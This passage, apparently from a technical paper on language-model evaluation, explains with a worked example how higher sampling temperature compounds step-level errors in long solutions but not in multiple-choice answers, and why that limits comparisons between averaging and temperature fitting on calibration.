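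However, raising the temperature makes errors build up over a long sampled solution, which does not happen on multiple-choice questions. If a solution takes 100 steps and each is sound with probability 0.995, the whole solution is sound about 61% of the time. If a higher temperature lowers the probability for each step to 0.99, the figure drops to 37%. On a multiple-choice question, temperature only divides the scores of a few answer options by a constant, which leaves the chosen option the same. Averaging's advantage in Pass@k is therefore not evidence that it would also beat a fitted temperature on ECE.
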